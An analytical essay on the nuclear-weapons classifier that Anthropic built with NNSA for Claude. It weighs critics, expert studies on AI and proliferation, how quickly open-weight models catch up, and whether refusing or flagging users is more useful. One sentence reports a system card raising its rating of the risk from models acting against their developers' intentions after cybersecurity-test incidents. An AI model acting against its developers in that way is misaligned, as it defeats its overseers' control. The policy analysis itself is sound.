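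The governments with the most to gain from AI may be the least likely to use a public chatbot. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) report on a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. They held a workshop and interviewed and surveyed experts, 20 to 42 of whom answered each of the main nuclear questions. The experts expected AI to help skilled governments most, especially those that could build their own systems and train them on classified data. Such a government has little reason to use an American company's chatbot.

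Terrorists and other non-state groups might well use a public chatbot, but few have acted on an interest in nuclear weapons. Conventional weapons are easier to get and control. Many of the experts also said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

The filter may therefore mostly catch people who could not build a weapon anyway. The main exception is trained scientists in a country that is starting a weapons programme and has no experience of this work. Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI could help such a country sort through large amounts of technical material. Its scientists might use a foreign chatbot out of habit, even if their superiors had forbidden it.

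### Secrets the model never saw

Because the results of NNSA's tests are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Claude gave the testers real help or only restated textbook material fluently.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that Claude had much to reveal. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes AI companies. In WIRED's October 2025 article, she called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

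Khlaaf also questioned what the tests could show. If a model that has never seen secrets answers a tester's questions badly, it probably lacks the knowledge. The result doesn't show whether the questions covered everything dangerous, yet NNSA drew on these tests when it wrote the list.

Khlaaf is right about the tests, but the list doesn't depend entirely on them. If the kite inspectors ask a chatbot 200 questions and it fails them all, they learn little about whether they chose the right questions. But they know about reed spacing from their own workshop and would list it whatever the chatbot answered. NNSA's experts could also write indicators from their own knowledge. Khlaaf's point weakens the claim that Claude was dangerous more than it weakens the list.

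Her argument about training data is less convincing, because a model that reasons well enough could combine public facts into a weapon design, as the Princeton student did in 1976.

In 2025 Khlaaf argued that language models were bad at the precise mathematics that weapons work requires. That premise is now out of date. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means rewriting a very long proof so that a computer can check every step. The models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They can probably do the mathematics in a physics textbook.

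Her argument about data has held up better. A computer can check a proof without any measurements, but it needs them to predict how a real material will behave, and governments keep many of them secret. Bajema and Zarka's experts also thought that a lack of data would limit AI's usefulness for nuclear weapons, and warned that designs that work in simulation often fail in practice. Better reasoning can make up for some missing data, but nobody without access to the secret tests knows how much.

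### Preparing for later models

Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying that much of its safety work, including the classifier, prepares for risks from future models. Later events have strengthened this reply. Anthropic and NNSA needed more than a year to go from the first tests to a working classifier, and the mathematical weakness that Khlaaf relied on disappeared in about the same time. A company that waited for proof of danger before starting work could have been unprotected for a year or more.

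But a company could defend almost any precaution by pointing to future models. The reply would be more persuasive if Anthropic said which abilities would make the filter necessary and what test result would convince it that the filter wasn't needed yet.

Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, made a similar request in the same WIRED article. He thought caution was reasonable, but wanted Anthropic to explain the risk model behind the filter, meaning who might do what with Claude's help. He also warned that secrecy requires the public to put a lot of trust in the people who decide what the classifier looks for.

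Anthropic could describe its risk model without revealing any physics. It could say, for example, whether it was mainly worried about small groups without expertise or about governments starting a weapons programme. A good filter would look different in each case. Refusals might be enough to thwart a small group that knows only the best-known chatbots. A government has the resources to look elsewhere, so noticing its questions might be more useful than refusing to answer them.

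Anthropic has been more open about other dangers. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions from very low to low, explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A similar statement about nuclear weapons would meet much of Stephenson's request.

### Knowledge or material

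An AI model's advice, however good, doesn't supply an attacker with plutonium or enriched uranium. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 study of nuclear security concludes that an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not knowledge. It suggests that protecting nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the abilities of AI models.

The study also finds that harmful knowledge is harder to isolate in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry. A biologist can name a dangerous virus, but much of the knowledge that would help someone steal nuclear material would also help them rob any well-guarded building. Each piece of that knowledge may be harmless on its own and already public.

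Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, give a longer account of the workshops behind the study. They say a group without state backing might be able to build a crude device using public information, which is why access to nuclear material matters so much. Participants generally expected AI to help attackers most with choosing a site and planning, though some pointed out that older software can also search large amounts of data. A filter against theft would need a different list from NNSA's, which covers weapons development.

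The workshops don't settle whether a filter for weapons development is useful. They left out weapons design because it was too secret, so they couldn't measure how much a chatbot would help with it. NNSA has the secret design information and considered a list worth writing. The list's existence also suggests that experts can isolate some harmful weapons knowledge, even if knowledge that would help a thief is harder to isolate.

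Bajema and Zarka did cover weapons development. They summarise their view of nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI may speed up design and manufacturing but can't produce nuclear material or replace hands-on experience. This is better evidence about the value of knowledge than the Forum's, but it is expert opinion that predates the models of 2026. They also warn that their assessment could change quickly.

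A weapon requires both material and knowledge, so scarce material makes the filter less valuable but not worthless. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material, and a chatbot's help would raise its chance of then building a working device from 10 to 20 percent. Without a filter, the overall chance is 2 in 10,000. A filter that kept the group from getting this help anywhere would halve that chance. Better guards who halved the chance of theft would reduce the risk just as much, and they would also reduce the risk from groups that never use a chatbot.

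The balance is different for a government that can make its own material. Knowledge may then be a larger part of what it lacks.

### A more worried view

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect AI to matter more than Bajema and Zarka do. They argue that general-purpose models will gain weapons-relevant skills without any company intending it, because the same mathematics and coding skills sell well in other industries. A lack of practical know-how has also held programmes back, and models might make up for some of it. Allison and Herzog agree that material remains a hard limit.

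One mathematical model simulates a race between technologies that help a country hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. Detection starts with a score of 50 and hiding with a score of 20. Detection improves in occasional steps, while hiding improves smoothly at a speed that depends on AI. The bigger the lead for hiding, the more likely a secret programme is to escape notice.

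The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a weapon within ten years. In the last two columns, more countries make an attempt when hiding it becomes much easier.

| Technologies for hiding double every | Detection improves as usual | Large early investment in detection | More countries tempted | More countries tempted, with the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
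| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and the assumptions largely determine them. The first two columns of results assume 0.05 attempts a year, from about ten capable countries with a 0.5 percent chance each. Detection never falls below 10 percent. Even if hiding were as easy as the model allows for the whole decade, the expected number of undetected attempts would be

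0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45

and the chance of at least one would be

1 − *e*^(−0.45) ≈ 36%

The 33 percent in the bottom row is already close to this ceiling. The increase to 76 percent comes from letting the attempt rate rise as high as 0.2 a year. Allison and Herzog say this assumption is based on plausibility, not precedent. In this model, the number of governments that want a weapon therefore matters at least as much as how capable AI becomes.

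The model does not include a chatbot filter. A filter could at most slow the spread of technologies for hiding a nuclear weapons program, and one company's filter would slow it very little. If AI improves very quickly, Allison and Herzog expect better detection to achieve less than restricting the most dangerous AI models or giving governments fewer reasons to want a nuclear weapon.

### Models without a filter

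If Claude refuses a request, the user can try another company's chatbot, or download a model and run it on their own computers. The developer of a downloaded model may have trained it to refuse some requests, but can't see or filter the conversation.

Downloadable models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes a downloadable model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

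Other measurements agree fairly well. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

All three measure general ability, so the gap on nuclear subjects could be longer or shorter. The largest downloadable models also need expensive hardware, which would stop some amateurs but not a government. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

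If a closed model became able to give some dangerous help on 1 January, and downloadable models caught up in three to four months, even a perfect filter would keep that help scarce only until April or May. A delay of a few months would matter little to a weapons programme that takes years.

Governments could try to restrict downloadable models. Allison and Herzog want export control agreements to cover models that people could adapt for weapons work. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. An American ban would not have covered Kimi, so it would have done little to widen the gap.

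Developers could instead remove dangerous material from a model's training data, as EleutherAI did for biology. The Frontier Model Forum mentions this as a possible safeguard for nuclear security but says its effectiveness is still an open question. Facts that are dangerous only in combination would also be difficult to remove, and a developer without NNSA's list might not know which ones to look for.

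### What a flag is worth

The filter looks more useful for detecting people than for stopping them. In the kite example, the refusals delayed only three builders. But 30 builders asked the chatbot, and a filter that catches nine in ten would flag 27 of them. All 27 revealed what they were trying to do, even though most would have learned nothing useful from the chatbot.

Khlaaf's argument about training data has little force here, because a question can reveal a plan even if the model has no secrets to give. It also matters less that another chatbot would have answered, or that the main obstacle to building a weapon is getting the material. Someone who asks a chatbot about weapons may later try to buy or steal material, and investigators who already know about that person have a better chance of stopping the attempt.

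A flag is this useful only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic has not said whether it would report a nuclear conversation to the authorities, and its staff can do little about a weapons programme beyond closing an account.

Refusing can also make builders harder to notice, because someone who is refused may move to a downloaded model, where nobody can see the next question. If the chatbot answers, the company can keep watching, but the builder may get help. Answering and watching is probably the better choice when the answer is easy to find in a library. The company should refuse in the rare case where the answer would really help, even if it can then no longer monitor the user.

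Anthropic's announcement of the filter may deter some people from misusing Claude, but it also gives careful ones a reason to look for help elsewhere. The filter will mainly catch people who are careless, impulsive or unaware of it. These are probably the least capable users, though a capable group may have one careless member.

The partnership can also give the government early warning. If downloadable models catch up with the best closed models in three or four months, a secret test of a new version of Claude shows NNSA roughly what anyone will soon be able to run at home. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, argue that AI companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but that judging when it is dangerous requires weapons experts. They propose a standing forum where both groups would decide which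 abilities need limits. If testers found that a new model could help with a step in making a weapon, officials would have a few months to tighten export checks on the equipment for that step, whether or not chatbots refused to discuss it.
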